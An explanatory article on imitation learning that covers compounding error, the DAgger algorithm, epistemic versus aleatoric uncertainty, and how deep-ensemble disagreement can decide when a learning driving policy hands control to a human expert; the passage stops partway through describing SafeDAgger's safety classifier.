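# Deep ensembles and asking for expert help in imitation learning

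## Imitation learning, unfamiliar situations and two kinds of uncertainty

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns a task from examples of someone else doing it. Engineers use it when good behaviour is easier to show than to write down. Training produces a policy, a rule that takes what the system observes and returns an action. The policy is now usually a neural network. The expert is the person or program whose behaviour the policy copies, and the learner is the policy in training. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the expert records a fixed set of demonstrations, and a training program fits the network to them without further input from the expert.

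One of the oldest examples of imitation learning is a car that learns to steer from a human driver. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a network that drove a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. The system shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels and passed the 960 values through five hidden units to 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for roughly five minutes while the network adjusted its weights to match the driver's steering. The network could then steer the van at up to its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

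Pomerleau noticed a flaw in this scheme. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no images of the van half off the road and no examples of steering back, but a network driving by itself will sometimes stray. He used software to shift each image by up to 1.25 metres and rotate it by up to 6 degrees, producing 14 extra images, and a simple steering model to calculate the correction for each. This works for a camera at a known height above a flat road, but there is no similar formula for how a robot arm should recover after knocking over a cup.

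### How a small error grows

This problem is called compounding error. A small mistake takes the car to a place the expert never visited, where the learner is more likely to make another mistake and move even further away. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Let e be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits, and let each of T steps cost between 0 and 1. The learner's expected total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as e × T². With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is the highest cost possible in 100 steps. ALVINN processed 25 images a second, so 100 steps would be four seconds of driving.

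If every mistake stayed isolated, a 1% error rate would produce one mistake in those 100 steps. The bound is much larger because e is an average, and the errors may all fall at the start. A policy that always errs on the first step, but would match the expert on the other 99 if it were still on the expert's path, also has an error rate of 1%. If that first error puts the car in a ditch, all 100 steps are lost. This case is contrived, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that problems exist in which the cost grows this fast. In a milder case, where the car has an independent 1% chance of error at each step and cannot recover, it leaves the road in 63% of runs and spends an average of 37 of the 100 steps off it. In a sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues quote, where each output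 becomes the next input, the formula gives about 29 mistakes.

The analysis so far counts each action as right or wrong, which suits pressing a button better than choosing a steering angle, since no network reproduces an angle exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with T, even in a stable system, where the effect of a nudge dies away by itself. Their result covers any smooth, deterministic policy that learns from recordings alone. Possible ways to avoid the exponential growth include policies that commit to several actions at a time, policies that generate actions with a particular kind of randomness (the "diffusion" policies now common in robotics), and demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states. Simchowitz and colleagues also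 note that for discrete actions the right training loss can sometimes stop the error from growing with T at all. The e × T² figure is therefore a worst case for one setting, and a given car may do much better or much worse.

### The DAgger loop

More recordings of good driving help little, because they show the same stretch of road from the same position. Ross and colleagues proposed collecting the missing examples from the situations the learner reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows.

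1. The expert drives, and the training program fits a first policy to the recordings.
2. The learner drives, and the system records every state it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action that would have been right there.
4. The new pairs join all the old ones, and the program retrains the policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, after which the policy that does best on held-out tests is the result.

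In step 2 the expert may keep part of the control. At each moment the car carries out either the expert's action or the learner's, chosen at random, and the probability of choosing the expert's falls from round to round. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the expert drives the first round and the learner drives all the others, often did best.

One test of DAgger used a kart-racing video game whose track floats in space, so a steering error can make the kart fall off. A policy trained only on a human's laps did not improve when it was given more of them. DAgger collected one lap of data, or about 1,000 labels, in each round. The kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

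DAgger also adds data, so *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) ran a control experiment to test whether the number of labels or their source mattered more. The source mattered more. A policy for retrieving objects from clutter succeeded in 66.7% of trials with 26,373 labels from expert-controlled runs, and in 87.8% with the same number of labels from states the learner had reached. With 111,555 labels, success was 78.8% using expert-controlled runs and 90.7% using DAgger.

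The mathematical guarantee is more conditional than the experiments might suggest. Let e′ be the average error of the best single policy on the states met over all the rounds, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that at least one policy in the sequence has an expected cost of

expert's cost + u × T × e′ + a constant

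or less. If a good driver can bring the car back into its lane within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. With u = 5, e′ = 0.01 and T = 100 the middle term is 5, where the bound for behaviour cloning was 100. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the advantage is gone. The proof also needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T, and a loss function shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Deep networks do not in general have one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds the reminder that the bound is only as good as the loss some policy can achieve on the states the learner visits.

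DAgger has two practical problems. First, it takes a lot of the expert's time, because every recorded state needs a label. At 25 images a second, an hour of driving yields 90,000 images, and the human must give the right steering angle for each while the learner controls the car. Second, a half-trained learner has to drive. The game put a fallen kart back on the track, but nothing does that for a car on a real road. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) observe in *DropoutDAgger* that the odds of the weighted coin don't depend on what the learner is about to do, so a highly unsafe action is as likely to go through as a harmless one. Later variants of DAgger lessen both problems by calling on the expert only in selected states, so they need a signal for selecting those states.

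### Two reasons to be unsure

Uncertainty is the obvious candidate for such a signal, but it comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real choice in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. To illustrate the difference, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare asking whether a coin will land heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but they could look the word up in a dictionary, while nothing would tell them the result of the coin toss in advance.

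In driving, the equivalent of the coin is a fork where the driver turned left on half of the recorded days and right on the other half. The camera image does not show which way today's trip goes, and more recordings of the same fork will not change that. The equivalent of the Swahili word is a gravel shoulder onto which a gust has just pushed the car. No recording starts from there, but the driver would know at once what to do. Asking for help at the fork would only add one more left or right turn to evenly split data, whereas asking on the shoulder would give the learner an answer that it cannot find any other way and can use again. Only epistemic uncertainty is therefore a reason to ask. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to an agent that must decide regardless. It matters once the agent can postpone the decision or gather more information.

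What counts as aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the learner can observe. If the network also receives the planned route as input, the uncertainty at the fork disappears. Aleatoric uncertainty can still be harmful. Menda and colleagues simulated a car that had to leave a room using very noisy distance readings, while the expert knew the car's exact position. More labels would not have made the readings less noisy, but the expert could still steer better than the learner. Noise of that sort can justify slowing down or handing over control for a while, but not collecting another label.

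Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more data would remove, but this definition also has a gap. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, addresses it with a small example. Inputs are either type 0 or type 1, but all the training examples are type 0, with labels set by a fair coin flip. The answer for type 1 is a hidden bit unrelated to the type 0 examples. A million more type 0 examples leave the uncertainty about type 1 at exactly one bit, while a single type 1 example removes it. Driving in the centre of the lane is close to this case, because another thousand hours of it leave the learner as uncertain about the shoulder as before. Young also considers the case where a small share of the data does come from the missing region, and finds that the amount of data needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. If one image in 100,000 shows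 the shoulder, the learner needs roughly 100,000 images to start learning about it, or one well-timed question to the driver. This seems the best argument for a learner to ask when it can.

### Confidence far from the data

The car on the shoulder is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those it was trained on. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. The shift can come from the learner's own errors or from a change in its surroundings. For example, Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, and it drove that road well. But the van swerved from side to side when it drove in the opposite direction. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found that the network had relied heavily on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. All 30 of the network's outputs represented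 steering directions, so it had no way to signal that a road was unfamiliar.

Many networks attach a confidence score to their answers, but asking for help only when the score is low fails far from the training data, where a wrong answer can still score highly. Google PAIR's interactive demonstration *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* uses a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Such a network can classify a picture of a shoe as a "2" with 100% confidence, because its scores for the ten digits must add up to one, with nothing reserved for images that are not digits. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that this can happen even with ordinary photographs, some of which a well-known image classifier labelled wrongly with more than 80% confidence.

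A one-line model shows how this happens. Suppose a network's only input is the car's distance x to the left of the lane centre, in metres, and it gives the probability of steering right as 1/(1 + exp(−4x)). In the recordings, x stays within half a metre of zero. At x = 0.5 the network gives steering right a probability of 88%. At x = 3, where it has no training data, the probability is 99.999%, although the car may already be in the ditch and the right action may be to stop. Training set the coefficient 4 using data from near the centre, but the formula applies it at every distance.

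Scores are well calibrated when the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among all the moments when the network assigns 90% probability to an action, the driver takes that action 90% of the time. Correcting the scores to improve calibration is useful, but calibration is an average over some collection of situations, so scores that are well calibrated for driving in the centre of the lane may be badly wrong when the car is on the shoulder. Calibrated scores can also be uninformative. A network that matches the driver 95% of the time and reports 95% at every moment is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to decide when to ask for help.

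The demonstration from Google PAIR points to another warning sign, disagreement between networks. Training does little to constrain a network's answers away from its data. Several networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same recordings (a deep ensemble) will therefore tend to agree in the lane, which the recordings cover, but differ on the shoulder, where there is no data. It is disputed whether this pattern is reliable; Young argues that the amount of disagreement reflects the training procedure and need not follow the epistemic uncertainty at all. The practical question is whether the learner can use disagreement to ask for help early enough for the driver to prevent an accident, but rarely enough that the driver isn't simply driving the car.

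## Training a deep ensemble and measuring its disagreement

One set of recordings can train any number of networks. Engineers had long averaged the predictions of several networks to improve accuracy. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed using them to measure uncertainty as well. The main alternative at the time was a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value and takes considerably more work to build and train. The ensemble method has five steps when applied to the car.

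1. The engineer gives the network two outputs for the steering angle, a mean and a variance.
2. The training program makes five copies of the network and fills each with different random starting weights.
3. It trains each copy separately on all the recordings, shuffling them into a different order each time.
4. It can also add slightly altered images to the training data, a step that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat as optional.
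5. On the road, every camera image passes through all five networks, and the program combines their outputs.

### What each network learns

An ordinary network gives a single steering angle, and training makes its squared error as small as possible. A network with two outputs can learn from the negative log-likelihood instead. If the driver steered at angle y, and the network gives mean μ and variance σ², the loss for that example is

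½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + a constant.

Predicting a larger variance reduces the penalty for a wrong mean, but it also increases the log term, so a large variance everywhere doesn't minimize the loss. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. If the mean is off by 2 degrees, the loss without its constant is 1.19 for a variance of 4, 7.31 for an overconfident variance of 0.25, and 2.32 for an overcautious variance of 100. Over many similar images, the best variance is the average squared error, so the second output learns to reflect how much the driver's steering varies in that kind of place.

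Statisticians call such a loss a proper scoring rule, which means that no prediction scores better on average than the true distribution. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is already one, so a policy that chooses among a few discrete actions can be trained as usual. For continuous actions, the formula assumes a bell curve, which does not fit every situation. If the driver turned 30 degrees left at a fork on half the days and 30 degrees right on the other half, the best bell curve has a mean of 0 and a variance of 900, and a car that followed the mean would drive between the two roads. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest using a mixture of several curves in such cases.

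The optional step is adversarial training. For each image, the program calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then shifts the pixel that way by 1% of its range (2.55 on a scale from 0 to 255). The network then trains on the altered image with the original label, which should make its output change more smoothly near the training examples. In tests by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, this helped with handwritten digits at every ensemble size. With photographed digits, it helped a single network slightly and larger ensembles less. It made no significant difference when the network had to predict a quantity rather than a class.

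### The original results

The largest of the original experiments used ImageNet, then the standard collection of photographs for testing image recognition. One network put the wrong label first on 22.2% of the test images, an ensemble of five on 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten on 18.7%. Adding a second network brought nearly half of the improvement from one network to ten, and five networks brought 88% of it. The networks date from 2016, so the error rates themselves are now only of historical interest. But the diminishing gains are still the usual argument for using five members, the default that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend.

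A smaller experiment is closer to the problem of the car on the shoulder. The researchers trained networks to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST, then showed them letters in the same format, from a dataset called NotMNIST. No answer could be right, so the best response was to spread the probability evenly over the ten digits. The researchers compared the ensemble with MC-dropout, which uses less computation and runs one network several times with random parts of it switched off. Both methods were confident on digits. On letters, the ensemble's probabilities spread out further as it gained members, while MC-dropout remained almost certain about some of them. Many of MC-dropout's answers were wrong even above a high confidence threshold.

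The ensemble was weakest on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Its members agreed on that letter more than on any other. Members can therefore agree on an unfamiliar image if it resembles a familiar one. This might happen with a gravel shoulder that has the same colour and texture as the road.

The digit experiment measured the spread of the averaged probabilities, which also rises when each network is individually unsure. That hardly mattered with clear digits and meaningless letters. A driving policy needs a more carefully chosen score, because this one would not distinguish the fork, where each network is unsure, from the shoulder, where the networks disagree.

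### Why the members differ

A deep network's loss has many low points, and training runs that start from different weights settle in different ones that fit the recordings about equally well. Separate training would be useless if every run ended in the same place. This happens when fitting a straight line by least squares, because the loss has a single lowest point that every starting position leads to.

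A random starting weight can survive training. Let x again be the car's distance to the left of the lane centre in metres, with recordings only up to half a metre from the centre. Suppose the driver steers 4x degrees to the right there, and two networks learn this. Each network also has a hidden unit that outputs max(0, x − 0.5), which is zero on every recorded image. The weight on this unit therefore has no effect on the loss, and training does not change it. If the weight started at 2 in one network and −10 in the other, the two steer identically within half a metre of the centre. At x = 3 the unit outputs 2.5, so the first network steers 12 + 5 = 17 degrees to the right, while the second steers 12 − 25 = −13 degrees to the right, which means 13 degrees to the left.

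The example also shows why the size of the disagreement should be interpreted cautiously. Many training programs use weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero unless the data hold it in place. Enough weight decay would reduce both leftover weights to zero, and both networks would then steer 12 degrees to the right at x = 3. The disagreement would be gone, even though the recordings would contain no more information about the shoulder than before. This is a simple case of Young's objection that disagreement reflects the training procedure.

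Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan measured how differently two networks behave by the share of test inputs on which they give different labels. They did not rely on comparing weights, because two networks with the same hidden units in a different order have different weights but compute the same function. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, applied this measure to a classifier for industrial parts. They trained the ensemble on computer-generated images of five parts, then tested it on new images of those parts and on images of ten others. The members disagreed orders of magnitude more often on the ten unknown parts, although nothing in their training encouraged disagreement.

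Researchers disagree about what to call the result. A fully Bayesian treatment would average the predictions of every possible setting of the weights, with each setting weighted by its probability given the data. An ensemble instead averages the predictions of the five settings that training found, weighted equally. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, notes that a few runs are not guaranteed to cover the plausible settings. An ensemble may still do better than a more principled method, because its five runs can reach five separate regions of good settings, while a common Bayesian approximation describes only the area around one such setting.

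Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe the method as non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging is a way to identify the correct model, assuming it is among the candidates, whereas an ensemble keeps combining its members, which may be an advantage when none of them is correct. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) nevertheless presents an ensemble as an approximation to a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. If the approximation were exact, an engineer could convert the ensemble's variance directly into the probability of a given steering error. But the variance of five trained networks is only a raw score, and the engineer has to run tests to learn which values precede trouble.

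### A score for continuous actions

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat the five outputs as an equal mixture of five bell curves. If member m gives mean μₘ and variance σₘ², and μ̄ is the average of the means, the variance of the mixture is the average of (σₘ² + μₘ²), minus μ̄². Rearranging gives

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means.

The average of the members' variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, here the natural variation in the driver's steering. The variance of the members' means is the disagreement, which estimates epistemic uncertainty.

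Suppose that for an image from the middle of the lane the five means are 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 1.8 degrees to the right. Their average is 2.0, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.10, so the variance is 0.10 / 5 = 0.02. For an image from the shoulder the means are −6, 1, 4, 9 and 2. Their average is again 2.0, but the squared differences are 64, 1, 4, 49 and 0, and the variance is 118 / 5 = 23.6. A car that follows the average steers 2 degrees to the right in both places. As standard deviations, the spreads are 0.14 and 4.9 degrees. (Some software divides by four instead of five, which gives 0.025 and 29.5, so a threshold chosen with one formula is wrong for the other.)

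Adding the members' own variances can change which situation looks worse. If every member predicts a variance of 1 on the shoulder, where their means have a variance of 23.6, the total is 24.6. On a familiar bridge where crosswinds make the driver's steering vary a lot, the members' means again have a variance of 0.02, but each member predicts a variance of 25, so the total is 25.02. A learner that asks for help when the total is high would ask on the bridge before it asked on the shoulder, although it has plenty of recordings of the bridge. Using only the variance of the means, which measures disagreement, correctly ranks the shoulder above the bridge.

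The predicted variance alone cannot show how well the model has learned the function. Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2022) make this point in *NOMU* for noiseless data, where the correct noise variance is zero everywhere, however well the model has learned the function. A network trained on smooth driving learns to predict a small variance and may still do so on the shoulder, where no training data supports its mean or its variance.

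Most robots need several numbers for each action. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) computes the variance of each number across the members, then averages the variances. This is simple, but it can hide disagreement about a single number. If the members of an arm's ensemble agree on six numbers and have a variance of 0.7 on the seventh, which might control the grip, the average is only 0.1. The average also depends on the units. Brake settings between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so they would barely count next to steering angles in degrees unless the engineer rescaled both.

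The variance is also noisy with only five members. If the members' answers to an image were independent draws from a bell curve, the relative standard error of the variance would be √(2/(M − 1)) for M members, or 71% for five and 47% for ten. A disagreement of 0.02 is still easy to tell from one of 23.6, but 4 is hard to tell from 6. The ImageNet curve flattened at about five members because it tracked the average prediction, which stabilizes with fewer members than the spread does. Menda and colleagues used ten networks for a simulated pendulum and, to save time, five for a larger task. They note that larger ensembles measure the spread more accurately.

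### A score for discrete actions

When the policy chooses from a list, such as left or right, each member gives a probability for every option, and entropy replaces variance. The entropy of a set of probabilities p is the sum of −p log p over the options. It is zero if one option has probability 1 and highest when all options are equally likely. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two options has an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

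Thuy and Benoit use the standard division into two parts. The entropy of the members' averaged probabilities measures total uncertainty, and the average of the members' separate entropies measures the aleatoric part. What remains is the disagreement:

mutual information = entropy of the average − average of the entropies.

If four members at the fork each give left and right a probability of 50%, their average is also 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each member's entropy is also 0.69, so the mutual information is 0. If two of the four members on the shoulder instead give left a probability of 100% and the other two give right 100%, the average is still 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69. But each member's entropy is 0, so the mutual information is 0.69 nats. Any score computed from the average alone would be the same in both cases.

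The score is much higher when the dissenting member is confident. If three members are certain of left and one is certain of right, the mutual information is 0.56 nats. If three give left 90% and the fourth gives it 50%, it is only 0.08 nats. The score also can't exceed log M, where M is the number of members. With five members the maximum is 1.61 nats, even for a policy like ALVINN's with 30 steering directions, where total uncertainty can reach 3.40 nats. An engineer who adds or removes members therefore has to change the threshold.

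Published disagreement scores are not always on the same scale. Thuy and Benoit use bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of each member's divergence from the average, which is exactly M times the mutual information for an ensemble of M members. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) points to a larger obstacle, which is that some families of methods measure uncertainty by mutual information and others by variance, making them hard to compare.

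### Squared error instead of log-likelihood

The best-known uses of ensembles in imitation learning depart from the recipe. Menda and colleagues train their networks on squared error, so each network outputs an action without a variance, and the only uncertainty score available is the variance across the networks' actions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already tested this method and found it worse. On a dataset of Boston house prices, five squared-error networks had a negative log-likelihood of 17.28 (lower is better), compared with 2.41 for five networks that also predicted a variance. Even a single network that predicted a variance scored 2.55. When predicting a song's release year, the squared-error networks produced intervals that should have contained 80% of the true answers but contained only 20%.

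These numbers are striking, but a learner can decide whether to ask for help without accurate intervals. It only needs a score that is higher on the shoulder than in the lane. An interval that must contain 80% of the observed answers has to allow for noise in those answers, which the disagreement between members deliberately leaves out. The lane example would fail the same test. With a disagreement of 0.02, the 80% interval is 0.18 degrees either side of the mean. If the driver's own steering has a variance of 1, that interval contains about 14% of the driver's actions, even when the mean is exactly right.

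Squared error is easiest to defend when the expert's labels contain no noise. In the pendulum experiment, the expert was a formula that always gave the same action in the same state, so there was no noise variance to learn. Menda and colleagues also used squared error in their second experiment, in which a simulated running robot copied an expert with some randomness in its actions. They concede that predicting a variance would have suited this expert, but they kept squared error because networks trained this way are easier to train and their disagreement still captures epistemic uncertainty.

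The researchers support the choice with a small comparison. They fitted a wavy curve to eight noise-free points using four methods: a Gaussian process, an ensemble of ten squared-error networks, an ensemble of ten networks with predicted variances, and MC-dropout. The two ensembles looked most like the Gaussian process, and the squared-error ensemble needed 300 passes through the data while the other needed 2,400. This evidence is thin because the researchers judged by eye, after rescaling each method's uncertainty to the same total, so they compared only the shape of the uncertainty, not its size. The ensemble with predicted variances also had a learning rate ten times lower, which may explain much of its slowness.

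Accuracy is another reason to prefer squared error. In the original tests, squared-error ensembles had a lower average error on six of the ten datasets, although some of the gaps were small relative to their error bars. This may be because the formula for training with a predicted variance divides each squared error by that variance, so a network learns less from examples where it predicts a wide spread. A policy that drives by the mean may do better without that weighting. There is a strong case for predicting a variance when the noise itself should affect what the car does, as with the very noisy distance sensor in the previous section, or when someone wants to use the total variance to forecast error.

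### Resampled data instead of the whole dataset

Hoque and colleagues instead give each member a bootstrap sample, which is the same size as the dataset and drawn from it at random with repeats allowed. They present this as following *EnsembleDAgger*, although the training settings that Menda and colleagues list do not include it. In a dataset of N examples, the chance that N draws miss a particular example is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 37% for large N, so each member sees about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report, without giving figures, that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse. Deep networks usually improve with more data, and random starting weights already make the members differ.

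Resampling the data makes sense for models that always reach the same solution when trained on the same data, such as a straight line, because only different data can make the ensemble members differ. The same would be true of a large pretrained network that is frozen except for a linear final layer trained with weight decay.

For ordinary deep policies, the effect of resampling depends on whether the program resamples individual steps or whole demonstrations. Hoque and colleagues resample individual steps, and neighbouring steps are nearly duplicates. At 25 images a second, the chance that a bootstrap sample misses all the images from a given second is about 0.37²⁵, or 1 in 70 billion. Each member therefore trains on practically every situation the expert visited, so resampling can do little harm but also adds little variety. If the program resampled whole demonstrations and only one included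 a roundabout, each member would have a 37% chance of never training on a roundabout. On average, about two members out of five would have no training data for roundabouts, and the ensemble would tend to disagree there. That disagreement may be useful in a signal for requesting more examples, but the same two members would make the averaged policy worse at roundabouts.

### What an ensemble costs

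An ensemble of five networks needs five times as much training and storage as a single network, and five times as much computation for each action. The networks can be trained in parallel, and they can also run in parallel on the car if it has enough processors. DAgger adds more training because it retrains the policy in every round. Fifteen rounds with five members take 75 training runs, while behaviour cloning with one network takes one. The extra storage and computing time on the robot are harder to avoid, and several methods are designed to produce the same signal with less of them.

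MC-dropout is the easiest to add. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of hidden units at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Normally all units stay on once training ends. MC-dropout keeps switching some of them off when the network is in use and treats the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. An engineer only has to train and store one network, and can apply the method to an existing network that was trained with dropout. Menda and colleagues used dropout in *DropoutDAgger* before they moved to ensembles.

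The weakness of MC-dropout is that its spread comes from noise whose strength the engineer chooses. Suppose one hidden unit contributes 5 degrees to the steering angle and dropout removes it 10% of the time. That unit alone adds 25 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.25 to the variance, and training on a thousand more hours of the same road will not reduce it if the contribution stays at 5 degrees. Heiss and colleagues observe this effect in noise-free tests, where the uncertainty forms a band of roughly even width that does not narrow at the training points. Klein reviewed an experiment on a noisy sine wave and found that MC-dropout's epistemic uncertainty did not rise outside the training data, apart from one peak in the middle of the range with one type of hidden unit. Deep ensembles worked with several types of hidden unit and gave stable results with about ten members. MC-dropout is therefore a poor basis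 for deciding when to ask the expert, because its uncertainty can be too high in familiar situations and too low in unfamiliar ones.

Other substitutes keep several members but let them share weights. A batch ensemble has one full set of weights and gives each member two short lists of multipliers for every layer, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, eight separate networks would need 8 × 10,000 = 80,000 weights, while a batch ensemble of eight needs 10,000 + 8 × 200 = 11,600. A snapshot ensemble trains one network, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, and saves a copy each time the network settles. A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) ensemble trains one network to process several images at once, with a separate output for each. After training, every input receives the same image.

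Thuy and Benoit compared these methods on the industrial parts, with a small network of about 81,000 weights. The computational requirements below are multiples of those of a single network.

| Method | Members | Training time | Running time | Stored weights | Accuracy on known parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 97.72% |
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 98.53% |
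| Batch ensemble | 8 | 1.85 | about 1.5 | about 1.1 | 98.65% |
| Snapshot ensemble | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 97.15% |
| MIMO ensemble | 3 | 1.5 | about 1.15 | about 1 | 96.63% |

The batch ensemble was as accurate as the deep ensemble, and both showed much more disagreement on unknown parts than on known ones. The snapshot and MIMO ensembles also became less certain on unknown parts, but mostly because each member was unsure, and disagreement between members increased little. A learner that uses mutual information to decide when to ask for help would miss most of this added uncertainty. These results come from one small network and one set of synthetic images, so they are only a reason to try a batch ensemble on a robot.

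Klein compares deep ensembles with the repulsive last-layer ensemble, a method he helped to develop that shares even more of the network among its members. One network extracts features from the image, and ten small output layers, or heads, turn those features into ten answers. Because heads that share everything else could end up giving similar answers, an extra term in the loss pushes their answers apart on unlabelled images from outside the training data. On a small embedded processor, a batch of 128 images took 81.7 milliseconds with ten separate networks, 7.9 with the shared network and ten heads, and 8.2 with a single network. The saving depends on the heads' share of the computation. With a tiny two-layer network, ten heads took three times as long as a single network, while the full ensemble took ten times as long.

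The signal was still good in tests on digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous. The networks had to give unfamiliar images a higher epistemic score than ambiguous digits, which is the same distinction as between the shoulder and the fork. Given one random image of each kind, five separate networks ranked the pair correctly 94% of the time and the basic version of the shared network 96%, a difference within the error bars. A version whose heads were pushed apart on other handwritten characters reached 99.5%. These gains take tuning, because the type of hidden unit, the strength of the push and the choice of extra images all affected the results. Pushing the heads apart on the training images themselves would create false uncertainty and reduce accuracy.

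NOMU, the method of Heiss and colleagues, has a similar requirement but does not use an ensemble. It adds a small second network that outputs the uncertainty directly. The loss pushes this output towards zero at the training examples and up everywhere else. An engineer can attach the second network to a policy that is already trained, provided the training data are still available. Heiss and colleagues developed NOMU partly because they found that deep ensembles can give unreasonably low uncertainty far from the data. They report that it does at least as well as the leading methods at predicting numbers, though their tests focus on scarce, noise-free data. Inputs away from the training examples are also easy to define when each input is a few numbers, but much harder to define for camera images, because nearly all possible images look like static.

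Heads that share a network receive only the features that the shared part extracts. If that part has learned to ignore the texture of the ground, it may extract identical features from a gravel shoulder and an asphalt lane, and all ten heads will then give the same answers on the shoulder as they do in the lane. Klein lists extra constraints on the shared network that reduce this kind of collapse. Five separate networks are less likely to all miss the texture, though they may.

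## Handing control to the expert when the ensemble disagrees

A disagreement score is only useful once a rule acts on it. In the DAgger loop, the rule fits naturally at the step where the system chooses between the learner's action and the expert's. Menda and colleagues call the rule that makes this choice the decision rule, and they describe several variants of DAgger as the same loop of driving, labelling and retraining with different decision rules.

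### Rules for choosing who acts

Plain DAgger flips a weighted coin at each step to decide whether the expert or the learner acts. In round i, the expert acts with probability β₀ × λⁱ, where β₀ is the starting probability and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With β₀ = 1 and λ = 0.63, the expert acts on 63% of the steps in round 1 and on 1% in round 10.

SafeDAgger replaces the coin with a comparison:

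1. The learner and the expert each give an action for the current state.
2. The program measures the discrepancy, which is the distance between the two actions.
3. If the discrepancy is at most a threshold τ, the learner acts. Otherwise the expert acts.

EnsembleDAgger adds a test of disagreement, which Menda and colleagues call doubt:

1. Each member gives an action, and the program computes the average and the variance.
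2. If the variance is above a threshold χ, the expert acts.
3. Otherwise the program compares the average with the expert's action. If the squared distance is above τ, the expert acts.
4. If both tests pass, the learner carries out the average action.

On the gravel shoulder in the previous section, the five members steered −6, 1, 4, 9 and 2 degrees to the right, which averages 2. If the driver would also steer 2 degrees, the discrepancy is zero and SafeDAgger leaves the learner in control. EnsembleDAgger with χ = 1 hands control to the driver because the variance, 23.6, exceeds χ. In the lane, where the variance was 0.02, the learner keeps control as long as its average is close enough to the driver's action.

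As χ goes to infinity, every state passes the disagreement test and EnsembleDAgger becomes SafeDAgger. As τ goes to infinity, only the disagreement test remains. With τ at zero, the expert acts at practically every step, and the data are the same as in behaviour cloning. Menda and colleagues argue that raising τ too far does less harm than raising χ too far. Members that agree have usually trained on similar states, so their average tends to be close to the expert's action anyway. But an average close to the expert's action does not imply that the members agree, as the shoulder example shows.

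The disagreement test can run without the expert because it only compares the members with each other. The discrepancy test needs the expert's action in the same state where the program is deciding whether to involve the expert. Menda and colleagues point out that EnsembleDAgger has to query the expert for this comparison only when the disagreement test passes. But when that test fails, the expert takes over and supplies an action anyway, so under the full rule the driver has to give a steering angle at every step. The driver could rest while the members agree only if the program used the disagreement test alone.

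### A classifier that predicts the discrepancy

SafeDAgger avoids this problem by using a second network, the safety classifier. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, Zhang and Cho trained this classifier to predict from the camera image whether the discrepancy would exceed τ. The classifier approximates the rule given above, which measures the discrepancy directly. Their full procedure is as follows.

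1. The expert drives and records two sets of data. The program trains the policy on one of them.
2. The program compares the policy's steering with the expert's on both sets, marks each image as safe or unsafe, and trains the classifier on these marks.
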